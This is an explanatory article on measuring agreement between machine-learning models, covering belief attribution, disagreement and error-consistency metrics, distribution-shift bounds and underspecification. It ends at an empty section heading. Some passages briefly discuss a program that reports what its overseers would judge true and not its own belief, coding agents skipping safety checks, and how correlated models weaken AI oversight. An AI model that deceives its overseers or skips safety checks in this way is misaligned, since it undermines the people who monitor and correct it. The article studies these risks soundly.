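# Do AI systems that agree in their beliefs also behave alike on new inputs?

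## What does it mean for two learned systems to agree?

A learned system, or model, is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, not from rules written by hand. Spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots are examples. In the simplest sense, two learned systems agree when they return the same output for the same input. Whether this means that they hold the same view, or that one could replace the other without anyone noticing, depends on which inputs someone has compared and on whether the systems share only their answers or also their beliefs and actions.

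### Models, training runs and new inputs

Mathematically, a model is a function that takes an input x and returns an output f_θ(x), where θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. For the large language models behind chatbots, Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the input as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and the output as a probability for each token that might come next. Such a model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and each setting of them gives a different procedure for computing the probabilities.

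Training adjusts a model's parameters step by step to lower its loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers in the training data. One complete fitting is called a training run. The starting parameters and the order of the training examples are usually random, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs with the same data and code but different seeds normally end with different parameters, and the resulting models may or may not give the same outputs.

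Developers test a finished model on held-out inputs, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that answers questions about weather reports, in which temperatures average 10 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Another report of that kind would be held-out. Reports from hotter countries, with an average of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, are out-of-distribution. So are reports from a station whose jammed wind gauge shows "no wind" every day, although each report looks ordinary on its own.

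### Two models that no familiar input can separate

Suppose a training set contains the whole numbers from 1 to 100, labeled "yes" below 50 and "no" otherwise. Model A outputs "yes" below 50 and "no" everywhere else. Model B outputs "yes" below 50 and above 1,000, and "no" in between. Both fit the training data perfectly. Holding out twenty of the hundred numbers for a test would not reveal a difference, and neither would testing every whole number up to 1,000. The models disagree on every number above that.

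The disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two systems give different outputs, is therefore zero for the numbers from 1 to 100, 50% for the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and 90% for the numbers from 1 to 10,000. The rate is defined only for a specified set of inputs. The labels do not show which model is right, because the person who wrote them could have had either rule in mind. Most people find model B contrived, but that preference does not come from the data. Only experiments can show whether training procedures also favour the simpler rule.

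Learned systems that agree on familiar inputs sometimes appear to agree on new ones too, though the first kind of agreement doesn't guarantee the second. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment with the board game Othello, in which every game begins with one of four moves. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from games with three of these openings, and it played equally well in games with the fourth. In an interview with Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Hase, who studies the inner workings of language models, says he wants to know how a model reached its answer as well as what the answer was, because nobody can test every situation that matters.

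### Outputs, beliefs and actions

Classifiers that sort numbers can be compared only by their outputs, but systems that answer questions and carry out tasks can agree or differ in their verdicts (the answers they give when asked for a judgement), their beliefs and their actions. Suppose two medical systems read the same patient's record and both answer "no" when asked whether the patient has kidney disease. One puts the probability of disease at 5% and the other at 40%, and only the second orders a test. They agree in verdict but differ in belief and action. Systems can also agree in belief and differ in action. If both put the probability at 10%, one might still order the test because its designers gave more weight to missing a case.

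Belief here means a degree of confidence that something is true, which philosophers call a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) pairs credence with utility, a numerical counterpart of desire that ranks outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. He stresses that the difference between the two matters a great deal. A system that believes a war has broken out and a system that has war as its goal may both represent the same proposition.

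### How researchers ascribe beliefs to a language model

Nobody can observe a credence directly, in a person or a machine. Researchers estimate a model's credences by prompting it to report them, examining its internals, or inferring them from its choices.

Asking is the cheapest. A researcher types "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and, if the reply is 75%, records a credence of 0.75. Keeling and Street, from whom the example comes, doubt that the reply is reliable. A language model produces text by a weighted lottery over tokens, so the same question can bring 75% on one occasion and 90% on the next. Researchers can instead ask a hundred times who directed the film and count the answers: 95 replies of "Fincher" suggest high confidence, 40 suggest much less. But the count depends on settings that the user picks. The most important is the temperature T, which enters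 the formula that turns the model's raw score x for each token into a probability p:

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

If a model can answer only "true" or "false" and "true" has a probability of 75% at temperature T = 1, it has a probability of 90% at T = 0.5 and about 63% at T = 2, even though the model's parameters are the same. Keeling and Street allow that sampling from the full set of tokens at T = 1, the usual value in training, would remove this distortion. But they think there would still be no reason to believe that the frequency of an answer tracks a degree of belief.

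Friedl and colleagues describe a further problem that repetition cannot solve. Suppose that the weather program has to answer whether the sun was shining, and that its developers have no sunshine readings. One program could report its own best guess, while another could report whatever the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers judge correctly, the two give the same answers and get the same feedback, just as models A and B do below 1,000. Their answers can differ when the developers are mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest program, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such a strategy could still produce an honest program, and the theorem leaves open strategies that use something besides behaviour.

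Researchers usually look inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's representations, the patterns of internal activity that inputs produce. In the Othello experiment, the language model was given only lists of moves, never a board. Probes still identified from its activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe alone shows only a correlation, so researchers also changed the activity that represented a black piece on a given square to the pattern for a white one. Chalmers reports that the model's moves then fit the altered board, which is better evidence that the model uses the information.

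A board position is easier to pin down than belief in general. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions for counting an internal representation as a belief. The representation should be accurate where the system would be expected to be right, cohere with the system's other representations, work the same way across subject areas, and help produce the output. Existing probes do not always meet these conditions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a probe that learned to separate true from false affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones. Later probes did better, but Friedman and Duede see no consensus that language models have beliefs.

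Economists prefer to infer beliefs from choices. If a system has credence p in an event, and a bet wins r points if the event happens and loses one point if it does not, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). A system that accepts at r = 4 and declines at r = 2 thus behaves as if its credence lay between 20% and 33%. The inference needs an assumption about what the system values, since a risk-averse agent with a higher credence might turn down the same bet. The general foundation is Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent's preferences, if they satisfy certain axioms of rationality, determine a unique credence function and a utility function that is unique up to its zero point and scale. Smolin and Wilder (2026) apply the idea experimentally in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

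Different methods of measuring belief can give different results for one model, so they can also give different results when comparing two. For example, two models may state the same confidence in a claim but bet differently on it. A report that two models share a belief is therefore incomplete unless it includes the method used to measure the belief.

### Whether language models have beliefs at all

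Some critics think it is a mistake to ask whether models agree. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a blog post written as a dialogue, a listener objects to the word "beliefs" because models are "just patterns of activation". The speaker replies that people's beliefs are untidy too: they shift with the method of asking and often fail to explain what people decide. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, two models that both print "yes" have not agreed on anything.

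Another well-known objection is that a system trained to predict the next word can only repeat statistical patterns. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it, and that human thinking also relies heavily on learned patterns. The Othello result supports their point about representation, but it is weaker evidence of belief, which most theories also tie to a disposition to act.

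Interpretationism, which the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, holds that what a system believes depends entirely on how it behaves. In the rough definition that Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Dennett, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), calls such a system "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The system's beliefs are then the ones that, together with some set of desires, best predict what it does.

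Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Someone who opens an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade, and an observer cannot tell which from that action alone. Interpretationists also care about what a system is disposed to do, including in situations that have never arisen. Models A and B have different dispositions even before anyone tests them on a number above 1,000. For an interpretationist, then, perfect agreement on tests is evidence of shared beliefs but does not prove them.

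Chalmers contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who can use only the subject's behaviour, with David Lewis's, who may use every physical fact about the subject. He reports that the purely behavioural programme has gradually fallen out of favour, and that theories basing content on use alone often leave it indeterminate. Lewis's version is more than a thought experiment for artificial networks, because engineers can record every parameter and activation.

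Language models also fit the interpretationist picture awkwardly. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans, are naturally described as having beliefs and goals. But a user's prompt sets those goals, a session typically begins with no memory of the last one, and small changes of wording can alter the behaviour. The apparent goals may be a patchwork of effects from different stages of training and from instructions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that beliefs also depend far more on context in language models than in people or animals. It is also unclear what would hold the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder consider the trained model, one instance of it processing a particular text, and the persona it adopts. They concede that a sceptic could accept all their predictive results and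 still deny that the models believe anything.

We can compare systems without settling much of this. Chalmers suggests a broader category that covers even a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70, whether or not it has a mind. If two systems have degrees of confidence in this thin sense, we can ask whether they share them and what follows if they do.

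### The same word for different concepts

Suppose that models A and B print "small" wherever they used to print "yes". They apply the word to the same numbers up to 1,000, but only model B applies it to 5,000, so the word never expressed the same concept in both models.

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a case from the history of astronomy to distinguish two kinds of disagreement, divergence and misalignment. Divergence is the distance between two people's judgements. If P_G(S) and P_U(S) are the probabilities that Galileo and Pope Urban VIII gave to the claim S that the sun is the centre of the universe, their divergence on S is |P_G(S) − P_U(S)|, which was large. Misalignment is a difference in how two people represent the subject. Early Earth-centred and Sun-centred models gave very similar predictions of where the planets would appear, so Galileo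 and the Pope would have agreed on the date of the next eclipse. The cycles of Venus distinguished the two models, but most observations of the stars did not, and each side could read them as confirmation.

Misalignment can also lead two learners to draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In an example from Oktar and colleagues, two people hear the same source argue that humans are changing the climate. One assumes that the source tends to be right and the other that it tends to be wrong, so their beliefs move in opposite directions, and more testimony moves them further apart. Two systems that agree today could come to disagree in the same way after reading the same document.

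Friedman and Duede point out that a probe for truth may have learned to detect a neighbouring concept, such as what experts widely believe, if the two coincide on the labelled examples. Two models could then label the same thousand sentences "true", one by tracking truth and the other by tracking expert opinion, and disagree on the first sentence about which the experts are wrong. A single model's answers can also be inconsistent. After researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised travellers to fly to Rome to see the tower. Yet, as Chalmers notes, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still did not produce the tower's name. If a model's answer changes with the direction of the question, it is weak evidence that the model holds a belief, and so weak evidence that two models share one.

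Agreement between learned systems therefore raises three questions, each of which needs its own evidence. Does agreement on tested inputs carry over to new ones, or do the systems diverge outside the tested range, as models A and B do? Does a system act on the beliefs that its statements or internals suggest? Do two systems that share beliefs and act on them also have the same goals?

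## How is agreement in output and action measured?

To find out whether agreement carries over to new inputs, researchers first need a way to measure it. Suppose two models answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and each model gets 90 right. Both are right on 85 questions, both are wrong on 5, and only one is right on the other 10. How similar the models look depends on the measure.

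### The disagreement rate

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, which engineers who regularly retrain models call churn. For models f and g and a set of N inputs it is

D(f, g) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x_i) ≠ g(x_i)]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. In the example, D is 10% if the models choose the same wrong option on all five questions that both get wrong, and 15% if they choose different ones each time. The calculation needs no answer key, so it also works on new inputs that nobody has labelled.

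The disagreement rate is hard to interpret without the models' accuracies. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models with 90% and 91% accuracy. They disagree on 1% of cases if the better model is right wherever the other one is, and on 19% if they never err on the same case. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image classifier five times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The runs were all about 91.7% accurate, but two of them disagreed on about 8% of the test images on average. Runs with identical starting parameters and data order still disagreed on 3.7% of images when trained on graphics processors, whose arithmetic is not exactly repeatable.

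Disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, which for these classifiers is just under 17%. The 8% is therefore about half of what their accuracy allows. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, includes a version of the rate that makes this adjustment. With error rates e_1 and e_2, it is

(D − |e_1 − e_2|) / (min(e_1 + e_2, 1) − |e_1 − e_2|)

which runs from 0, the least disagreement possible at those error rates, to 1, the most.

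Pairwise rates can also understate disagreement in a group. If three models each get a different 5 of 100 questions wrong, any two of them disagree on 10 questions, but all three agree on only 85. The rate suits only outputs that either match or don't. For models that predict a quantity, such as a price, *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) measures disagreement by how far apart the two predictions are.

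### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that removes this effect. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong. If the models have accuracies p_1 and p_2, independent errors would make them both right or both wrong on a share c_exp of questions, and kappa compares this with the observed share c_obs:

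c_exp = p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 0.82. The models in the example have a c_obs of 0.90, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. A kappa of 1 means that two models err on exactly the same questions. A kappa of 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative kappa means that they overlap less.

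Geirhos and colleagues compared image classifiers with people on altered pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes. The classifiers' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. Kappa between classifiers and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one of two equally accurate models copies the other with probability p and otherwise answers independently, kappa equals p. The two models in the example thus agree as much as if one had copied 44% of its results from the other.

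Two models can also reach a kappa of 0.44 without copying. This happens if they always get the same 80 of 100 questions right and have an even chance on each of the other 20, independently of each other. Each is then 90% accurate on average, and they are both right or both wrong on an average of 90 questions. Their agreement beyond chance comes only from finding the same questions hard. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares the reasoning that language models write in different languages, corrects for difficulty. It ranks each question by in how many of seven languages it is answered correctly, and compares cases at the same rank.

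Kappa can also be low just because the two models differ in accuracy. If one model is 95% accurate and the other 60%, they are both right or both wrong on at most 65% of questions. Chance alone would produce 59%, so kappa cannot exceed about 0.15. If exactly one model is perfect, kappa is 0 whatever the other model does. If both are perfect, the formula divides by zero, so error consistency provides no information about two models that pass every test.

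### Matching wrong answers and CAPA

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer a model gives. In the example, kappa is 0.44 whether the models choose the same option on the five questions that both get wrong or never do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, look only at questions that both models get wrong and measure how often the wrong answers match:

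S = (questions with the same wrong answer) / (questions that both get wrong)

If models chose at random among three wrong options, S would be 1/3. On one set of such questions, S averaged about 0.6 across pairs of language models.

Random choice may be too low a standard, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *FinExam-10K* (2026) reports that on 369 hard questions from professional finance exams, a median of 92% of the models' wrong answers were the most popular wrong option, against about 61% expected under random choice. Examiners build wrong options around plausible mistakes, so this concentration doesn't prove that the models share an internal mechanism.

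Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), in which different wrong answers count as disagreement and the models' probabilities replace their single answers. Its formula has the same shape as kappa:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_o p_1(o) p_2(o)

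c_exp = m_1 m_2 + (1 − m_1)(1 − m_2) × (average of 1/(k − 1))

Here p_1(o) and p_2(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o on question x, m_1 and m_2 are the average probabilities they give to the right option, and k is the number of options. The observed term c_obs is the probability that two answers, one drawn at random from each model, match. The chance term c_exp is the probability of a match if the models were independent and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

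If only the chosen answers are available, a researcher can give each a probability of 1. In the example, c_exp is then 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. CAPA is about 0.46 if the models choose the same wrong option on all five shared errors and about 0.20 if they always choose different ones. For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues drop the second term of c_exp, because independent models would almost never produce the same wrong text.

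Two identical models can get a low CAPA score. Suppose that both give the right option a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question. Answers drawn from them match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The chance term is also 0.68, so CAPA is 0, the score of two independent models. Goel and colleagues prove that any models with some uncertainty score below 1, and they defend this because it separates confident agreement from unconfident agreement. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) uses the matching probability from CAPA on its own to test networks assembled from parts of two others, since networks with similar overall accuracy can give different answers to individual inputs.

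### Differences between probabilities

Suppose that model A complies with a certain request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, while model B complies 60% of the time and refuses 40%. The most likely response is the same for both, so a comparison of top responses shows no disagreement. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the full distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_o P(o) log₂(P(o) / Q(o))

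KL(A‖B) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits

KL(A‖B) measures how strongly, on average, one response from A indicates that it came from A and not from B. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that the response came from A. KL(B‖A) is about 0.45 bits. If A sometimes does something that B never does, KL(A‖B) is infinite, and the same holds with A and B swapped.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model with the average of the two. Here the average M is 75% compliance and 25% refusal, and

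JS(A, B) = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M) ≈ 0.09 bits

The result is the same in both directions and ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1 bit, for distributions with no outcome in common. Neither divergence corrects for accuracy. As Goel and colleagues point out, two models that put most of their probability on the right answers will have similar distributions for that reason alone.

Probabilities can also help explain why models' single answers disagree. The 8% disagreement among the CIFAR-10 classifiers might have come from near ties, where a tiny change in probability changes the answer. Bhojanapalli and colleagues checked this by dividing each model's probabilities by its highest one and taking half the total absolute difference between models. The average was 9.2%, so near ties alone did not explain the disagreement.

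### Sampling noise

Language models usually sample their responses, so comparing one response from each of two models mixes the difference between the models with the randomness within each. For example, model A might refuse a request 10% of the time and model B 40% of the time. One response would be a refusal and the other not in 48% of pairs drawn from B alone, but in only 42% of pairs with one response from each model.

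One correction is to subtract the average disagreement within the models from the disagreement between them:

D_AB − ½(D_AA + D_BB) = 0.42 − ½(0.18 + 0.48) = 0.09

For a choice between two responses, the result is the squared difference between the rates, here (0.9 − 0.6)², so it is zero when the rates are equal. Estimating the terms takes repeated sampling. Always taking the most probable response would remove the randomness, but a model that complies 51% of the time and one that complies 49% of the time would then appear to behave in opposite ways.

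In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ran each model five times on every question and compared every run of one model with every run of the other, up to 25 pairings in all. If the first model gives the wrong answer "B" in three runs and the right answer in two, and the second gives "B" in four runs and the right answer in one, the models share a wrong answer in 12 pairings and are both right in 2. Tieman and Markou divide the 12 by the 23 pairings in which at least one model is wrong, which gives 0.522.

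They then estimate chance agreement from the other models in the study. If those models' wrong answers match each other 70% of the time on this question, the chance figure is 0.522 × 0.7, or about 0.365. The corrected score is (0.522 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) ≈ 0.25. This accounts for the tempting wrong option better than assuming random choice, but the score depends on which other models the study includes.

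Researchers who compare refusal rates over many requests often report a correlation, which noise pushes towards zero. The usual remedy is to measure each model's reliability, the correlation between its own rates in two separate batches of samples, and to divide:

r_corrected = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

If the observed correlation between two models is 0.60 and each has a reliability of 0.75, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.80. With few samples, the reliability estimates are uncertain, and the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

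Kappa is uncertain when a test has few questions, even with many samples per question. In the example, kappa would be 0.22 with three shared errors instead of five, and 0.67 with seven. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They recalculate kappa many times, each time on questions drawn at random from the test, with repeats allowed. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. When they reanalysed two influential benchmarks, the gap between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between image models were not statistically significant.

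### Comparing actions

For a single decision, researchers can compare how often two systems choose each option in each situation. Comparing only totals can miss differences, because two models can each refuse 100 of 1,000 requests without refusing any of the same ones. If a_s and b_s are the two models' refusal rates in situation s, the average of |a_s − b_s| across situations measures how much they differ. Researchers can also compare a model's choices with those its stated beliefs would recommend, but this measures consistency within one model rather than agreement between two.

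Behavior is harder to compare on longer tasks. An agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions, may take hundreds of steps. If two agents have a 99% chance of choosing the same action at each step, whatever happened before, they will match on all of the first 100 steps only 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Small differences in the rate of a rare action also accumulate. If one coding agent skips a safety check at 1% of steps and another at 2%, the first has a 39% chance of skipping at least one check in 50 steps, and the second a 64% chance.

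The Kullback-Leibler divergence over a whole sequence of actions makes the accumulation exact. If the two agents work in the same environment, it is the sum over steps of the average divergence between their next actions, given the histories that the first agent produces:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E_{h∼P}[KL(P(a_t | h) ‖ Q(a_t | h))]

Here h is the history up to step t and a_t is the next action. An average divergence of 0.05 bits per step adds up to 1 bit over twenty steps.

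An action also changes what the agent sees next. If one agent deletes a file and the other keeps it, they face different inputs from then on, which may explain later differences in their behavior. A researcher can keep the inputs equal by giving both agents the same recorded history at every step and comparing only the next action. This isolates differences in choice but can't show whether a small difference would grow. Letting both agents run freely shows how far they diverge, but not how much of the divergence comes from a single early step.

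Different sequences of actions may lead to the same result. Suppose that one agent opens a file, edits it, tests it and submits it, while another reads the instructions first and then does the same. Comparing the sequences position by position finds no match in the first four steps. The edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, is only 1. But it would also be 1 if the extra action were deleting the only backup. Researchers therefore need to compare the final state and how serious each difference is, as well as the steps.

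Tieman and Markou compare whole sequences by compressing them. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression and C(xy) the compressed length of x followed by y, the distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Two similar texts compress well together because the second adds little that is new. If they compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,500 bytes together, the distance between them is (1,500 − 1,000)/1,200, or about 0.42. Tieman and Markou applied this measure to the responses of 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts. They also scrambled the order of the bytes in each response and removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the scrambled versions.

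Models with a larger distance remaining after the scrambling step tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, even after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and without the scrambling step, a larger raw distance was associated with more shared wrong answers. The formula could also be applied to a log of an agent's actions and observations, but Tieman and Markou tested it only on text from models without tools.

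## How differently can systems that agree on every test behave on new inputs?

Two models that agree on every test can still disagree about anything the tests left out. How often they disagree in a new setting depends on how much more common the untested cases are there.

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the familiar setting and Q(x) its probability in the new one. Let e be the rate at which models f and g disagree on familiar inputs. Suppose that no input is more than C times as likely in the new setting, so that Q(x) ≤ C·P(x) for every x. Then

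D_new = Σ_x Q(x) 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)]

≤ C Σ_x P(x) 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] = C·e

Each disagreement becomes at most C times as frequent, so the total does too.

Developers do not know e, because they test only a sample. The chance that 1,000 inputs drawn at random from the familiar source produce no disagreement is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once e exceeds about 0.3%. If developers see no disagreement in such a test, the 95% upper bound on e is therefore about 0.3%. With that bound, the models disagree on at most 3% of new inputs if C is 10, and at most 30% if C is 100. Once C exceeds about 330, the limit passes 100% and rules nothing out. Ten times as many tests without a disagreement would make each limit ten times smaller.

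Two models can disagree as often as the limit allows. Models A and B, from the example at the start, disagree on every number above 1,000. Suppose that 0.1% of familiar numbers are that large, and that each of them is 50 times as likely in the new setting. Then e is 0.1%, C is 50 and the models disagree on 5% of new inputs, which is exactly C·e. A test on 1,000 familiar numbers would have a 37% chance of including none of the large ones.

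In practice, C can be very large because it applies to whole inputs. If each word of a 100-word message is 1.1 times as likely in the new setting, given the words before it, the whole message is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely. So a modest change of style can make the bound useless for text.

Some new inputs have no counterpart among the old ones, so P(x) is zero for them and no value of C is large enough. If such inputs make up a share q of the new setting, the limit becomes C·e + q. In the example with C = 10, a q of 2% raises the limit from 3% to 5%. If all the new inputs are of this type, there is no limit. This is the case for models A and B if the familiar numbers stop at 100 and the new ones start above 1,000. The mathematics doesn't show whether ordinary training produces pairs like this, so researchers have retrained models many times to find out.

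### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out inputs similar to the training data. This is a problem when the models behave differently on other kinds of inputs, because nothing in the procedure distinguishes them.

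D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infectious disease, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts are therefore enough to estimate β − 1/D, but not β or D separately. A model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 has a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.6 and D = 2.5. Both fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 6% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for D determined which forecast their fitting procedure returned.

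Underspecification differs from the more familiar failure in which models learn a misleading feature of the training data. For example, some skin-cancer classifiers relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did help to predict the labels, so retraining would probably have reproduced the flaw. When a training procedure is underspecified, some retrained models fail on new inputs and others do not. Researchers can look for this pattern by retraining a model with only the random seed changed.

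Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, illustrate the problem with photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities. A classifier can label these photographs by the shape of the object or by the background, and the two rules give different labels only when the usual pairing is broken, as with a bird in a street. Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes, vol(H′)/vol(H), where H is the set of all models that a given design allows. H′ is the largest subset whose members all have low error on the training and validation data but give different predictions on new data. They conclude that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the best model for new data without a further assumption, such as a preference for shape over background. That preference would be a poor choice for recognizing materials by their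 texture.

### What happened when researchers retrained the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Every run started from the same copy of BERT, and the runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting parameters of the small classifier on top of BERT.

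On held-out examples from the familiar source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. The shortcut wrongly implies that "The lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so many of the models were applying the shortcut systematically.

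The models did not always differ on the new sentences. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", all 100 models scored between 0% and 4%, so they nearly always agreed on the wrong answer. The experiment also does not show that models can agree perfectly on familiar examples and then diverge on new ones. Once C reaches about 15, the bound allows a pair that disagrees on 6.9% of familiar examples to disagree on every new one.

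McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, and that chance determines which one it reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues divided the same 100 models by whether they used the shortcut, and got almost the same two groups as when they divided them by basin. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low loss, separated from other such regions by settings with higher loss.

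D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar test on images. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in seed, and their accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On strongly pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the original photographs were not reliably the best on the pixelated ones.

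They also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs from the classes that ObjectNet covers, and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. For a larger classifier called BiT, the rates were 9.4% and 25.3%.

Some of this increase comes from lower accuracy, since models that are often wrong have more opportunities to disagree. Two ResNet-50 copies were 75.9% accurate on the full ImageNet test, so they could have disagreed on at most 48% of photographs. They disagreed on 16.0%, a third of the maximum. On ObjectNet they were only 25.9% accurate, so they could have disagreed on every photograph, and they disagreed on about half. BiT reached 23% of the maximum on ImageNet and 26% on ObjectNet, so nearly all of its extra disagreement may come from the photographs being harder.

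But some copies were also better than others at recognizing objects in unusual settings. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread of the copies' accuracies with the spread expected if errors fell at random among them. The two were similar on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet, which tests this skill, the observed spread was clearly larger. For ResNet-50, the probability of a spread that large from random errors was 0.002.

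The same happened with medical images. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not used in training. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the familiar ones. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but for the fifth their probabilities were wrong in different ways. The test had only 287 photographs from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in variation was still statistically significant after D'Amour and colleagues accounted for sample size.

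In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half beat the remaining runs on the other half by an average of only 0.02 percentage points. The high-scoring runs had mostly been lucky in which images the test included.

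Jordan trained 1,000 copies of another classifier on ImageNet and found real differences in their accuracy on new inputs. With the effect of the limited test removed, the estimated standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. Among 50 copies, one would expect at least two to differ by more than a point on sketches. These differences are far smaller than those between the BERT models, and Jordan says it is not known why they appear when the inputs change.

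### Equal accuracy and different individuals

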